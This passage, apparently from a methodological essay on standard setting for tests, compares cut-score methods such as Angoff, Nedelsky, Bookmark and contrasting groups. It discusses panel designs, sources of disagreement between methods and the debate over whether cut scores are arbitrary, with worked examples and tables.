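The importance method was stricter all four times, by 12.8 points on average. With separate panels, the measured gap would have depended on which panel used which method. It would have averaged 21.5 points if panel A had used only the importance method and panel B only Angoff's, and 4.1 points if the assignment had been reversed.

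Discussion did not make the panels' results more alike either. After each panel discussed one of its tests, panel A's gap on test 1 grew to 23.0 points and panel B's gap on test 2 shrank to 6.3.

A crossover cannot remove a preference the panel members already hold. All 15 of these teachers co-wrote the paper, helped to refine both methods, and said they found the importance method more acceptable. That might have affected their ratings, although it is hard to say in which direction.

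If a crossover has only two panels and the gap between the methods is larger in one, the reason may be the order in which that panel used the methods or the way its members respond to them. Pitoniak (2002), in *Investigation of two standard setting methods for a licensure examination*, had this problem with two newer methods on an examination for American accountants. One panel used the Item Cluster method in the morning and the Direct Consensus method in the afternoon, and the other did the reverse. The Direct Consensus cut scores differed between the morning and afternoon, but a different panel set each one, so the difference could come from the people or from the time of day. Several panels in each order would separate the two explanations.

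Larger panels also help, because they reduce chance differences between groups. Olsen and Smith describe a 2008 study by Davis, Buckendahl, Chin and Gerrow, who divided 34 people into two panels of 17 and had them use the Angoff and Bookmark methods, in opposite orders, on an international licensing examination. The average cut scores were within two points of each other. This study provides better evidence than the home inspectors' examination that the two methods can agree.

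### Repeating the exercise with new panels

In *A Comparative Study of Standard-Setting Methods* (1983), Samuel Livingston and Michael Zieky repeated their comparison at eight schools, using reading and mathematics tests. They compared the borderline-group and contrasting-groups methods with Nedelsky's method at four of the schools and with Angoff's at the other four. Each school had separate reading and mathematics panels of three to five members each.

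Each panel used three methods, so the study could compare judgements of questions with judgements of pupils made by the same people. Its comparison of Angoff with Nedelsky was weaker because no school used both. Cut scores were higher at schools with more able pupils, so a difference in ability between the Angoff schools and the Nedelsky schools could be mistaken for a difference between the methods.

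The two examinee-centred methods gave similar results when the panel had sorted roughly equal numbers of pupils into each group. The Angoff and Nedelsky results were inconsistent from school to school, which a study at a single school could not have shown. Livingston and Zieky concluded that organisers should use methods based on real test takers' scores whenever possible. The inconsistency partly supports this conclusion, but panels of three to five people would produce uneven results even with a good method.

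In 1971, Lee Cronbach suggested a more systematic kind of repetition for checking the content of a test. Two equally competent teams would each build a test independently, and the differences between the tests would show how much the content depended on the team. Linn applies this "duplicate-construction experiment" to standard setting. Two independent panels of comparable people, under equally competent leaders, use the same method and instructions on the same test. The variance between their cut scores estimates the combined error from the panel and its leader.

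The spread of opinion within one panel is a poor substitute for the spread between panels, because members influence one another once they have talked. *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests* (Ho, Abu Kassim and colleagues, 2025) divided 12 dental teachers in Malaysia into two panels of six, matched on specialty, experience and academic rank, and trained them together. On 20 multiple-choice questions, one panel's final Angoff cut score was 49.3 per cent and the other's was 65.8. Members within each panel nearly agreed, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.9 points. Treating them as independent would give standard errors of about 1 point, far too small to explain the 16.5-point gap between panels. The panels had different moderators, which may have contributed to the gap. On ten short-answer questions, the gap was less than 5 points.

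Other researchers have found both large and small panel effects. In *An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results*, Clauser, Margolis and Clauser (2014) analysed six exercises with three panels each. The panel accounted for a large part of the error variance in four exercises and had a negligible effect in some cases. They recommend treating the variability seen in one panel as a lower bound on what new panels would show. But in *Consistency of Angoff-Based Standard-Setting Judgments*, Tannenbaum and Kannan (2015) compared two panels on each of nine licensing tests for teachers and, according to Ho and colleagues, found minimal differences. Those panels had 14 to 23 members, which probably helped keep the differences small.

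### Separating the variances

When several panels use each method, a researcher can estimate how much of the spread in cut scores comes from each source. Generalizability theory provides the statistical tools for this. Brennan and Lockwood (1980) used it in *A comparison of the Nedelsky and Angoff cutting score procedures*, in which five people applied both methods to a 126-question test. Because there was only one panel, Brennan and Lockwood could study differences between individuals but not between panels.

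For a design in which every panel uses every method, the cut score that panel *p* sets by method *m* is

X = μ + M + P + R,

where μ is the overall average, M is the effect of the method, P is the general strictness of the panel and R is whatever remains, including any tendency of that panel to respond unusually to that method. If the effects are independent, the variances add:

σ²(X) = σ²(M) + σ²(P) + σ²(R).

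The first term on the right is the method variance, meaning the spread that comes from the choice of method.

With two methods and two panels, the calculation needs only three differences. Let *a* be the difference between the methods' averages, *b* the difference between the panels' averages, and *c* the difference between the two panels' gaps. Then

σ²(R) = c²/4, σ²(M) = (a² − c²/4)/2 and σ²(P) = (b² − c²/4)/2.

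The subtraction is necessary because the leftover variation would make the averages differ somewhat even if neither the method nor the panel mattered. Averaging over the two tests in the study by Burr and colleagues gives a = 12.79, b = 8.68 and c = 10.18. The table shows these results beside those for the multiple-choice questions in the Malaysian study, where the second method was Ebel's.

| | Burr and colleagues | Ho and colleagues |
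|---|---|---|
| Panel A, Angoff | 42.42% | 49.29% |
| Panel A, second method | 60.30% | 47.38% |
| Panel B, Angoff | 38.83% | 65.83% |
| Panel B, second method | 46.53% | 55.92% |
| Method variance | 68.8 | 9.5 |
| Panel variance | 24.7 | 70.6 |
| Residual variance | 25.9 | 16.0 |

Method variance is 58 per cent of the total in the first study and only 10 per cent in the second, where the panel mattered far more than the method. These estimates are very rough and could easily be several times too large or too small, because each rests on only two methods and two panels. The Malaysian panels always used Angoff's method first, so any effect of order is mixed into the method variance.

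If each panel uses only one method, the researcher needs several panels per method to measure how much cut scores vary when the method is the same. That variation estimates σ²(P) and σ²(R) together. A gap between methods is evidence of a method effect only to the extent that it exceeds this variation.

The variances also help in planning how many panels to use. With *k* panels per method, the standard error of the gap between the methods' averages is √(2[σ²(P) + σ²(R)]/k) if the panels are separate. It is √(2σ²(R)/k) if the same *k* panels use both methods, because each panel's general strictness cancels. On the figures from Burr and colleagues, one separate panel per method gives a standard error of 10 points, which is too large for most purposes. Four per method, or eight in all, reduce it to 5. A crossover with two panels also gives about 5, provided that carry-over is small. I would therefore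 use a crossover with as many panels as the budget allows, and check the result against the first-round data from each panel's first method, which carry-over cannot have affected.

### What to fix before seeing the results

In 1980 Kleinke described a licensing case in which the method was changed to raise the pass rate. Some methods are so much more lenient than others that a board can often do this and present it as a technical improvement. The board may have good reasons to want more people to pass, but it should then argue openly for a lower performance standard. Researchers can unintentionally make a similar mistake if they run two methods, look at the pass rates and then find reasons to prefer one. Pitoniak noted that the Direct Consensus method gave pass rates closer to those of past examinations. That is a reasonable test if the organisers choose it in advance, but a much weaker one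 if they choose it after seeing the results.

The organisers should write down each method they will use, including the rule that turns judgements into a cut score. The name "Bookmark" alone is not specific enough. Olsen and Smith's Bookmark panel, for example, did not use a stated probability such as 0.67, and the cut score was the number of questions before the marker, without conversion through a statistical model.

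The organisers should also give the panels for both methods the same feedback at the same stage, and keep the ratings made before it. Data on how hard the questions were for real candidates can make panels' judgements more similar, whichever method they use. Ho and colleagues suggest that such data may explain why some earlier studies found close agreement between Angoff panels. They also cite a 2009 experiment by Clauser and colleagues in which panel members changed their ratings substantially to fit the data, even when the researchers had falsified it.

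Choosing how large a gap counts as a disagreement is harder. Olsen and Smith hypothesised that the cut scores would be the same, or that the ranges one standard error either side of them would overlap. This rule makes agreement easier to find with small panels, because their ranges are wide. A better rule starts from the decision. If a board would act differently over a gap of 5 points, the organisers can report agreement only when the whole confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and 5. Under that rule, the comparison for the home inspectors' examination would have been inconclusive.

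Finally, the plan should commit the organisers to reporting the cut score and failure rate for every method and panel. Burr and colleagues give cut scores without failure rates, so we cannot tell how many students a 13-point gap would affect. Linn's account of the North Carolina study gives failure rates but not cut scores, so we cannot tell how far apart the panels' cut scores were.

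## Tracing a disagreement to its cause

When the gap between two methods' cut scores is too large for chance or the choice of panel to explain, the organisers can often find its cause in data they already have. The ratings for each question, the pages where panel members put their markers and the lists of test takers judged competent contain more detail than the two cut scores. The known causes affect different questions or different test takers, so they leave different patterns in these data.

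### Nedelsky's missing values

A Nedelsky rating is one divided by the number of options left after the panel crosses out wrong answers, so it cannot fall between 0.50 and 1. According to Shepard's *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* (1980), a panel that crosses out every wrong answer sets an unrealistic cut score of 100 per cent, and a panel that always leaves one wrong answer sets a very generous 50 per cent.

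The missing values do not lower the cut score by themselves. The Angoff estimates for the invented dosing test range from 0.90 to 0.25 and total 5.80. If panel members replaced each estimate with the nearest value Nedelsky's method allows, the estimates for the three easiest questions would rise to 1 and the next three would fall to 0.50. The total would be 5.92, and the cut score would still be 6.

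Members have good reason to hesitate before recording a 1, because it means that a borderline nurse would recognise every wrong answer as wrong and so could not miss the question. This hesitation lowers the cut score. If members leave at least two options on every question, the total drops to 4.42 and the cut score to 5, and the failure rate among the 80 nurses falls from 29 to 16 per cent.

The assumption of blind guessing also lowers the cut score. A nurse who hesitates between two doses may still choose the right one 65 per cent of the time, but the method assumes 50 per cent.

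The organisers can test for this cause by comparing the Nedelsky and Angoff ratings question by question. If it is the cause, the Nedelsky ratings should be lower mainly on questions that the Angoff panel rated between 0.5 and 1. If asking members for a direct estimate on those questions closes most of the gap, the lack of Nedelsky values between 0.5 and 1 explains it.

The same mechanism can make Nedelsky's method strict. On a test of minimal skills, Shepard notes, a panel may feel that a competent person should rule out every wrong answer, which pushes the ratings towards 1. A Nedelsky cut score can also be lower than another method's and still fail many people. In Skakun and Kling's 1980 study of a general surgery examination, Nedelsky's method failed 23 per cent of the candidates, while a variant of Ebel's method failed 46 per cent.

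The yes/no form of Angoff's method has an even coarser scale, because every rating is 0 or 1. If a borderline candidate had a 70 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, the probability form would give a cut score of 70 per cent and the yes/no form 100 per cent. On a test that mixes easy and hard questions, the rounding errors mostly cancel. The dosing test would get six yeses, close to the 5.80 from the probabilities. Ricker (2006), in *Setting Cut-Scores*, describes a 1997 study by Impara and Plake in which both forms gave essentially the same cut score, although the panel had given its percentages immediately before its yeses and noes.

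### The response probability in the Bookmark method

The response probability (RP) is the number that defines "likely" in the instructions to a Bookmark panel. Under the Rasch model, the ability that corresponds to a marker on a question of difficulty δ is

θ = δ + ln(RP / (1 − RP)).

The last term is a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. At a probability of 0.50, the odds are 1 to 1 and the logit is 0. At 0.67, the odds are about 2 to 1 and the logit is 0.7. At 0.80, the odds are 4 to 1 and the logit is 1.4. Ability and difficulty are on the same logit scale, so raising the response probability from 0.50 to 0.80 raises the required ability by 1.4 logits if the marker stays where it is.

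For example, suppose a 50-question test has ten questions at each of the difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the panel puts its marker on a question of difficulty 0. The expected scores at the three abilities are 25.0, 31.0 and 36.3. Rounding up gives a cut score of 25, 31 or 37, depending on a number the organisers chose before the panel met.

In principle, the panel should cancel this effect by moving its markers. A borderline candidate has at least an 80 per cent chance of success on fewer questions than at least a 50 per cent chance, so a panel using 0.80 should place its markers earlier in the booklet. If every member adjusted perfectly, the response probability would not affect the cut score.

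The National Research Council's *Measuring Literacy* (2005) reports a test of whether panels do this. A committee brought together 42 specialists in adult education to set three cut scores for each part of a national literacy survey. It seated them at nine tables, gave three tables each response probability and asked them not to discuss their instructions with other tables. These are the medians for the 42 questions on using numbers, with the results for 0.80, 0.67 and 0.50 in that order:

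| Level | Page of the marker | Cut score on the survey's scale | Adults below the cut score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 14, 10.5, 11 | 283, 244, 235 | 51.7%, 29.2%, 25.4% |
| Intermediate | 30, 25, 26 | 349, 307, 284 | 88.9%, 67.6%, 52.4% |
| Advanced | 39, 38, 39 | 389, 351.5, 323 | 97.8%, 90.0%, 77.0% |

The group working with 0.80 should have placed its markers earliest in the booklet, but it placed them as late as the other groups did, or later. As a result, the share of adults below the basic level was about twice as high with 0.80 as with 0.50. Each group had only nine or ten people, so chance differences between them may explain some of this. The order of the questions also differed slightly between booklets, so the page numbers are not exactly comparable.

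Panels did adjust in some cases. On the questions about forms and tables, the group using a response probability of 0.50 put its basic marker on page 23, while the group using 0.67 put it between pages 12 and 13, and the cut scores were almost equal at 191 and 189. Over the whole experiment, the markers tended to move in the right direction, but usually by too little to be statistically significant. The cut scores generally did differ significantly. In a questionnaire afterwards, 27 of 37 members correctly described which way they would move their markers under another response probability. They seem to have understood the direction of the adjustment but could not judge its size.

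In a later experiment, reported in *The Choice of Response Probability in Bookmark Standard Setting*, Baldwin, Margolis and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned experts to response probabilities of 0.67 or 0.80 and also got substantially different cut scores. They question whether experts can make the consistent judgements that the method needs. The National Research Council's committee was less worried and kept the method with 0.67, the value its developers recommend, although nothing in the earlier experiment favoured that value over the others.

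Lin's (2006) *The Bookmark Procedure for Setting Cut-Scores and Finalizing Performance Standards* raises the concern that organisers could manipulate a cut score by changing the response probability. The two experiments justify that concern, because when a panel hardly reacts to the response probability, whoever picks it has much of the control over the cut score. The choice also varies in practice, as the South Carolina Department of Education's *2017 grade 3 reading SC READY standard setting report* used 0.50 with the Rasch model, while the Medical Council of Canada's *MCCQE Part I Standard setting report 2025* used 0.67.

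A smaller difference can come from which question the organisers convert into a cut score. Some use the marked question, and others, as Lin describes, use the one before it. If those two questions are 0.4 logits apart, the choice moves the cut score by more than half as much as raising the response probability from 0.50 to 0.67. Wyse (2009), in *A Comprehensive Item Response Theory Framework for Evaluating Standard Setting*, treats these gaps between questions as a separate source of bias, because a member may have in mind a level of ability that no marker position matches.

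Checking for all of these causes takes little work. The organisers convert both panels' markers again with the same response probability and the same rule, and see how much of the gap is left.

### The mix of test takers in contrasting groups

The earlier sections showed that doubling the number of competent nurses would lower the contrasting-groups cut score from 8 to 7. A formula gives the size of this effect when the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ. Call the people the panel judged competent masters and the rest non-masters. Let μM and μN be their average scores and pM and pN their shares of all test takers. At the score where masters and non-masters are equally common,

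cut score = (μM + μN)/2 + [σ² / (μM − μN)] × ln(pN / pM).

With averages of 70 and 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the fraction in brackets is 100/20 = 5. If the groups are the same size, the logarithm is 0 and the cut score is the midpoint, 60. If 80 per cent of the test takers are masters, ln(0.2/0.8) is −1.39 and the cut score drops to 53.1. If only 20 per cent are masters, it rises to 66.9. The test, the panel's idea of competence and the two groups' averages are the same in all three cases. The effect of relative group size may be why Livingston and Zieky found that the contrasting-groups and borderline-group methods agreed when the panel had sorted similar numbers of pupils into each group.

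The effect grows as the groups' averages get closer, because the fraction's denominator is the difference between them. Suppose the masters average 70, the non-masters average 65, and 80 per cent of the pupils are masters. The fraction is now 20 and the cut score is 39.8, far below the average of either group. About 2 pupils in 1,000 would fail.

Koffler (1980), in *A Comparison of Approaches for Setting Proficiency Standards*, found a similar result when comparing contrasting groups with Nedelsky's method on New Jersey's competency tests. The cut scores were not consistent and showed no pattern. In grade 11 mathematics, according to Shepard, the scores of teacher-identified masters and non-masters overlapped so much that the contrasting-groups cut score passed every pupil. It therefore could not identify pupils who lacked basic skills, which was the purpose of the test.

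Shepard offers a plausible explanation, though only as one possibility. The weakest pupils may have already dropped out of school by grade 11. The remaining pupils whom teachers called non-masters would have counted as marginal in a lower grade, and their scores were close to the masters'. If so, the problem lay in which pupils were left to be judged, and a more careful panel would not have solved it.

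The panel's strictness also affects the cut score. Suppose 40 clear masters average 70, 40 clear non-masters average 50 and 20 marginal pupils average 60, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. If the panel divides the marginal pupils evenly, the cut score is 60. If it calls them all non-masters, the cut score is 64, and if it calls them all masters, it is 56. Telling the panel to leave out doubtful cases only partly solves the problem because, as Shepard notes, panels differ in whom they regard as doubtful and may remove more people from one group than from the other.

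To see how much of a gap comes from the mix of masters and non-masters, the organisers can recompute the cut score as if the two groups were equal in size. Whether to adopt the recomputed score depends on what the cut score is for. The original score minimises classification errors among these test takers. The equal-weight score is steadier from year to year, but using it involves a value judgement, because when 80 per cent of test takers are masters, it means treating a wrong pass as four times as bad as a wrong fail.

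### Misjudged difficulty in Angoff ratings

Angoff's method requires panel members to know how borderline candidates will do on each question, but a question's difficulty can depend on details that an expert hardly notices. In one New Jersey assessment, seventh-grade pupils averaged 86 per cent on addition problems set out vertically and 46 per cent on problems set out horizontally.

The estimates can be tested directly by comparing them with the results of real borderline candidates. Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to predict how their own 724 pupils would do on each of the 50 questions of a district science test. The teachers' predictions were more accurate for their pupils as a whole than for the borderline pupils, but not highly accurate for either group. They knew the pupils and the curriculum, so a panel of outsiders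 would probably do no better.

*Relations between observed item difficulty levels and Angoff minimum passing levels* (Goodwin, 1999) reports somewhat more favourable results. The correlation between the Angoff ratings and borderline candidates' actual success rates was 0.55, so the ratings accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in difficulty. The correlation for all candidates together was 0.51. Goodwin counted 61 per cent of the borderline estimates as accurate. The panel's predictions for all candidates were too high by an average of 0.12 per question.

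Errors on single questions matter less than these figures suggest, as long as they go in both directions and partly cancel out. *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* (Tavakol, O'Brien and Stewart, 2023) studied eight medical teachers who had rated two 90-question tests, and found an average error of 0.14 per question. If errors of that size were independent and followed a bell curve, one teacher's total would typically be off by about 1.7 questions out of 90, and the average of all eight by less.

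This check doesn't require a separate group of borderline candidates. The analyst adds up one member's ratings and uses a statistical model of the test to find the ability at which a student would be expected to get that total. The model also gives the probability that such a student answers each question correctly, and the analyst compares these probabilities with the member's ratings. The analyst can identify a member whose ratings are erratic this way, but not one who is too strict on every question, because the ability is calculated from the member's own total and the differences between the ratings and the probabilities therefore always add up to zero.

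The errors that do move a cut score are the ones that lean in one direction. The best-known is compression, in which panel members pull their ratings towards the middle of the scale, too high for hard questions and too low for easy ones. A simple model of it is

rating = 0.5 + c(p − 0.5),

where p is the true probability and c is less than 1. With c = 0.7, a test on which borderline candidates really average 80 per cent gets a cut score of 71 per cent, and a test on which they average 35 per cent gets one of 39.5. Compression therefore makes Angoff's method too lenient on easy tests and too strict on hard ones, and has almost no effect on a test of middling difficulty. This could help to explain why Angoff's cut score is above another method's in one study and below it in the next.

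Wyse and Babcock (2019), in *A Method for Detecting Regression of Hard and Easy Item Angoff Ratings*, propose detecting compression with a scatterplot of the ratings and two ratios of standard deviations. Compressed ratings are less spread out than the probabilities they should match. In the simple model above, the ratio of the two spreads is c.

*Pass Rate Set by Borderline Regression Method but not by Modified Angoff* compares the two methods with and without the hardest questions, using the oral part of a European diploma for intensive-care doctors that 185 candidates took in 2018. The pass rate depended on question difficulty under Angoff's method, but not under borderline regression, which uses the candidates' real scores. This fits compression, because a panel that fully allowed for difficulty would have lowered its ratings on the hard questions enough to keep the pass rate steady.

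Members can also misjudge questions outside their own field. Clauser and Hambleton (2014) suggest that unfamiliar questions seem harder than they are, so requiring every member to rate every question may lower the cut score. If members rate 20 of 100 questions 0.15 too low, the cut score falls by 3 points. In the small study by Dwyer and colleagues, the difference was in the opposite direction, so the organisers should not assume they know the direction of this error. They can find the error by comparing specialists' and non-specialists' ratings of the same questions.

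### Feedback and discussion

Feedback can hide any of these causes or add a new one. Ricker reviews several studies of its effect on Angoff ratings. Busch and Jaeger (1990) found that repeated rounds made members' ratings more alike, and that data on question difficulty brought the ratings closer to that difficulty. Norcini, Shea and Kanya (1988) found that members used such data only about a quarter of the time, mostly on questions they had first rated as very easy or very hard. Chinn and Hertz (2002) found that the data influenced yes/no panels far more than panels that estimated percentages.

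The score data shown to panels usually come from all candidates, who on most tests do better than borderline ones. Suppose one panel starts at 48 per cent and another at 60, and both learn that the average candidate scored 76. If each panel moves a quarter of the way towards 76, their cut scores rise to 55 and 64. The gap shrinks from 12 points to 9, although neither panel has changed its idea of a borderline candidate.

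Ricker warns that agreement of this kind may come from the procedure and no longer reflect what panel members expect of candidates. That is a fair worry, but feedback can also correct mistakes. Wyse analysed ratings from panels that used Angoff's method and a version of Bookmark for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the US government's survey of school achievement. Possible biases in the cut scores were larger in the early rounds than in later rounds.

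Feedback also influences some panel members more than others. Peabody (2014), in *Effects of Item-Level Feedback on the Ratings Provided by Judges*, found that experts who had answered a question correctly tended to trust their own sense of its difficulty over the data they were shown. A panel of stronger experts may therefore revise its ratings less in response to feedback. The organisers could check for this by having members take the test before they see the answers and keeping their responses.

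### From the pattern to the cause

| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Check that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Nedelsky is lower than Angoff, mainly on questions that Angoff puts between 0.5 and 1 | No Nedelsky value between 0.5 and 1 | Ask for direct estimates on those questions and recompute |
| Two Bookmark cut scores differ although the markers are on nearly the same question | Different response probabilities or conversion rules | Convert both sets of markers in the same way |
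| The contrasting-groups cut score drops when abler people take the test, or passes almost everyone | Unequal or overlapping groups | Weight the groups equally and compare their average scores |
| Two contrasting-groups panels disagree about similar test takers | Different treatment of marginal people | Have both panels classify the same people, then move the marginal ones up and down |
| Angoff is more lenient than another method on easy tests and stricter on hard ones | Compression | Plot the ratings against borderline candidates' actual results |
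| Angoff ratings differ between specialists and others, mainly on specialist questions | Unfamiliar content | Recompute with specialists' ratings for those questions |
| The methods are far apart in the first round and close in the last | Feedback or discussion | Compare first-round results, and run a new panel without the data |
| The gap is about the same on easy and hard questions and survives the other checks | Different ideas of the borderline candidate | Have both panels judge the same sample of people or work |

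Several causes can operate at once, as they may in the invented hospital, where Angoff's method gave 5.80 and contrasting groups gave 8. The supervisors judged 36 nurses competent and 44 not yet competent, with a variance of about 2.7 within each group, so the formula puts the crossing point at 7.03. If the two groups were weighted equally, it would be at the midpoint, 6.79. The mix of nurses therefore accounts for only about a quarter of a point, but because the crossing point is rounded up, it raises the cut score from 7 to 8.

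About one point of the gap remains. The nine nurses whom the supervisors called borderline averaged 7.0, while the Angoff panel expected 5.8 from such nurses. Compression could explain only a little of this, because the panel's average rating of 0.58 is close to the middle of the scale. Even with c = 0.7, undoing the compression would raise the Angoff result only to 6.1. The hospital should next look at the nine nurses' answers question by question. If they beat the panel's estimates by similar amounts on easy and hard questions, the panel and the supervisors probably have different ideas of what a borderline nurse is.

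The organisers can correct some gaps, such as those caused by inconsistent Bookmark conversions or an unusual mix of test takers, by recalculating from judgements they already hold. Correcting for Nedelsky's missing values requires a few new ratings. Correcting for compression requires results from real borderline candidates. Somebody must first decide who is borderline, so this correction uses part of an examinee-centred method.

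Recalculation will not remove a gap that comes from different definitions of competence. Panelists using Jaeger's method judge what candidates should get right, while those using Angoff's estimate what borderline candidates would get right, so two perfectly accurate panels could set different cut scores. The importance ratings that Burr and colleagues tested against Angoff's method are a similar case, because they do not take difficulty into account.

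The response probability falls partly under both headings. Using one value for both panels removes an inconsistency, but the choice of value also sets how reliably a person must perform to count as able to do something. The National Research Council's committee thought 0.80 would suit a licensing examination, where a wrong pass has serious consequences, and 0.67 was enough for a survey that reports no individual scores.

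## What agreement and disagreement between methods can show

Two methods can still give cut scores 10 points apart after the organisers have corrected every error they can find. Specialists have argued since the 1970s about what such a gap means. Some took it as a sign that cut scores are arbitrary, and others thought it needed no explanation. A board needs a view on this even if its own two methods agree, because agreement supports a cut score only if disagreement would have counted against it.

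### The charge that cut scores are arbitrary

*Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976) started the dispute by attacking the idea of minimal competence. Glass, an educational researcher at the University of Colorado, saw skill as running continuously from none to excellent, with no point where competence begins. If someone names a minimum typing speed for secretaries, some working secretary types more slowly. He compared minimal competence to the "minimal lethal dose" in toxicology, a term implying that a slightly smaller dose would kill no animals. Toxicologists had dropped the term decades earlier because anyone who tested poisons knew there was no such dividing line.

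If there is no natural point at which competence begins, experts have to invent one, and different methods may lead them to different points. Glass's main evidence was the 23-percentage-point gap between the cut scores from Nedelsky's and Ebel's methods in Andrew and Hecht's study.

Glass wrote that every attempt he knew of to set a cut score is "either blatantly arbitrary or derives from a set of arbitrary premises". He thought that more technical methods only moved the arbitrary choice to a later step. An analyst can look for the cut score that minimises the harm from wrong passes and wrong fails, but somebody must first decide how much worse one error is than the other. In 1972 J. H. Block tried to find a cut score by experiment. He taught matrix algebra to 91 eighth-grade pupils and held four groups of them to different levels of mastery, from 65 to 95 per cent. The 95 per cent group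 did best on a later achievement test, but the 85 per cent group liked algebra most. To choose one level, a school would have to decide how much learning is worth compared with liking the subject.

Disagreement between methods supports only part of this case. It shows that the choice of method can decide who passes, so a board needs a reason for its choice. It does not prove that there is no correct cut score, just as two scales that disagree about a parcel do not prove that it has no weight. The argument from continuous skill would hold even if every method gave the same number, because experts can share a convention.

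According to Shepard, W. James Popham's 1978 reply became the most widely adopted. Popham held that standard setting is arbitrary only in the sense that it rests on judgement, not in the sense that it is capricious. Experts can think hard about the questions and settle on a level of performance they can defend.

Popham's reply to Glass answers a charge of carelessness, but nobody had shown that Andrew and Hecht's panel was careless. Its members came from the committee that had written the questions, and they followed two published methods in a well-designed study, yet they arrived at two very different cut scores. Shepard concluded that Popham had not refuted Glass.

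Popham, Ronald Hambleton and Michael Scriven also argued that a flawed cut score is better than none. Glass had already rejected this, citing a large Florida school district. Until 1975, the district placed pupils in classes for intellectual disability if their IQ was below 75. That year it switched to a combination of several cutoffs. So many pupils moved into regular classes that the first month of school was chaotic, and the administration brought back the old rule. Glass thought the district should have looked at the share of pupils in the special classes, about 10 per cent, and planned to reduce it to 7 or 8 per cent.

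Shepard's answer is more useful to a board because it gives conditions. A flawed cut score is better than none if somebody will make pass-fail decisions anyway and if the benefits outweigh the harm of misclassifying people. A licensing board meets the first condition because it has to pass or fail each candidate, but a ministry that wants to know whether its schools are improving can compare average scores without a cut score.

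### Different definitions under one label

Hambleton also argued in 1978 that Nedelsky's and Ebel's methods should be expected to produce different cut scores, because they give panel members different instructions and define competence differently. He therefore did not consider the gap a fault in the methods. Ebel had warned in 1972 that different approaches were likely to give different results.

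Shepard replied that this defence works only if the people who use the results know about the difference. A measurement specialist can tell from the procedures that the definitions differ, but a teacher or school board member usually can't, because both cut scores are labelled "minimally competent". She argued that results with the same name have to match, so results from methods that measure different things should have different names.

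Different names would be awkward for the invented hospital. A nurse who scores 7 has done better than the Angoff panel expected of a barely competent nurse, but supervisors judged most nurses with that score not yet competent. The ward could not decide from these two facts whether to let the nurse work out doses alone.

Linn cites figures from H. D. Hoover on the share of American fourth-grade pupils rated "proficient" in reading, which was 24, 40 and 55 per cent on three publishers' tests and 31 per cent on the government's survey. The tests and definitions differed as well as the methods, so these figures do not measure the effect of method. But the same label can mean different things, and a parent who reads that a child is proficient cannot tell which definition applies.

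Hambleton's defence also fits the evidence poorly. If two methods differ in a fixed way in how they define the standard, the same one should be stricter each time, but the comparisons show few such patterns apart from the usual leniency of Nedelsky's method. A board that attributes a gap to different definitions should be able to predict which method will give the higher cut score, and for most pairs it could not.

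### If there is no true cut score

Jaeger wrote in 1989 that much of the early research rested on an unstated assumption that standard setting has a right answer, just as estimating the average height of a population does. Jaeger thought that a right answer existed, if at all, only in the minds of the judges. Shepard had said much the same in 1984, and in 1994 Zieky also rejected the idea of a "true" standard.

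Cizek built this view into a definition of standard setting that borrows from the legal idea of due process. He defined standard setting as properly following a rational system of rules that produces a number. Two boards could both do this and reach different numbers without either making a mistake.

Even if no true cut score exists, some cut scores can be worse than others. In a chapter of *Standard Setting in Education* (Blömeke and Gustafsson, eds., 2017), Kane illustrates this with the number of life jackets on a ferry. There must be at least one for everybody on board, and beyond some number they cost too much and get in the way. No calculation gives a single correct number between those limits.

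Robert Brennan went further. Tavakol and colleagues quote his view that there is "little logical or empirical justification" for assuming that methods will or should converge. He thought it more important to interpret each result accurately. His doubt that they will converge fits the research well, but a board with two accurately interpreted cut scores still has to pass or fail the candidates who scored between them. The board can show a failed candidate that it followed its rules, but the candidate can still ask why it chose those rules when another respectable set would have led to a pass. Glass thought that anyone who objects to comparing methods should have to answer that question.

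Under Linn's approach, what a gap between methods means depends on what the board claims. If the board claims only that candidates met the standard that one panel set by Angoff's method, the results of other methods are irrelevant. If it claims that the candidates are competent, and means this to hold for any reasonable method it might have used, the spread between methods is error.

The four cut scores for the Kansas grade 8 reading test, for example, were 28, 39, 43 and 48 out of 60, with a standard deviation of about 8.5 questions. Under Linn's interpretation, that is also the standard error of a cut score from any one of those methods, although part of it comes from the different teachers who used each method. Averaging the four results would halve the standard error.

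The calculation assumes that the methods are a random draw from all those the board would accept. If the board had good grounds for excluding the method that gave 28, the standard deviation would drop to 4.5. The board also shouldn't treat predictable differences as random. If it knows that Nedelsky's method tends to be lenient, it can allow for that before calculating the error. Even so, Linn's approach seems right for most licensing boards, because the public reads a licence as a claim about competence, regardless of the method used to set the cut score.

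### How much agreement is worth

Kane adds in his later chapter that a second method's value as external evidence depends largely on its suitability and quality. He treats a cut score as a policy, so the aim is to find out whether the decisions based on it are reasonable, broadly acceptable and mostly beneficial. He also cites Lee Cronbach's rule that a claim deserves trust only after it has survived serious attempts to disprove it.

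Agreement between two methods supports a cut score most strongly when the second method could easily have given a different result. If a board would have dismissed a gap as the natural effect of using different methods, it has not tested its cut score and cannot treat agreement as confirmation. Agreement is also weak evidence if something other than a sound cut score would have produced it, such as carry-over between methods, shared feedback or the same poor description of a borderline candidate.

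Suppose an Angoff panel sets a cut score of 60 on a 100-point test, and the board thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the panel was 10 points too strict. "Too strict" can mean that the board, if it looked closely at real candidates, would find that they start to meet its performance standard at a score of about 50, so the term need not assume a true cut score. The board now runs the contrasting-groups method, whose result varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points.

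If different people make the new judgements and their errors are independent of the Angoff panel's, the new result should fall around 60 if the Angoff panel was right and around 50 if it was too strict. If the Angoff panel also sorts the candidates, it may carry most of its strictness with it. Suppose it carries four fifths. When the panel is too strict, the new result then falls around 58. These are the probabilities of two possible results:

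| Contrasting-groups result | Angoff panel was right | Angoff panel was too strict, independent errors | Angoff panel was too strict, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 to 63 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 47 to 53 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.14 |

The board can update its opinion with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(result if too strict) / P(result if right).

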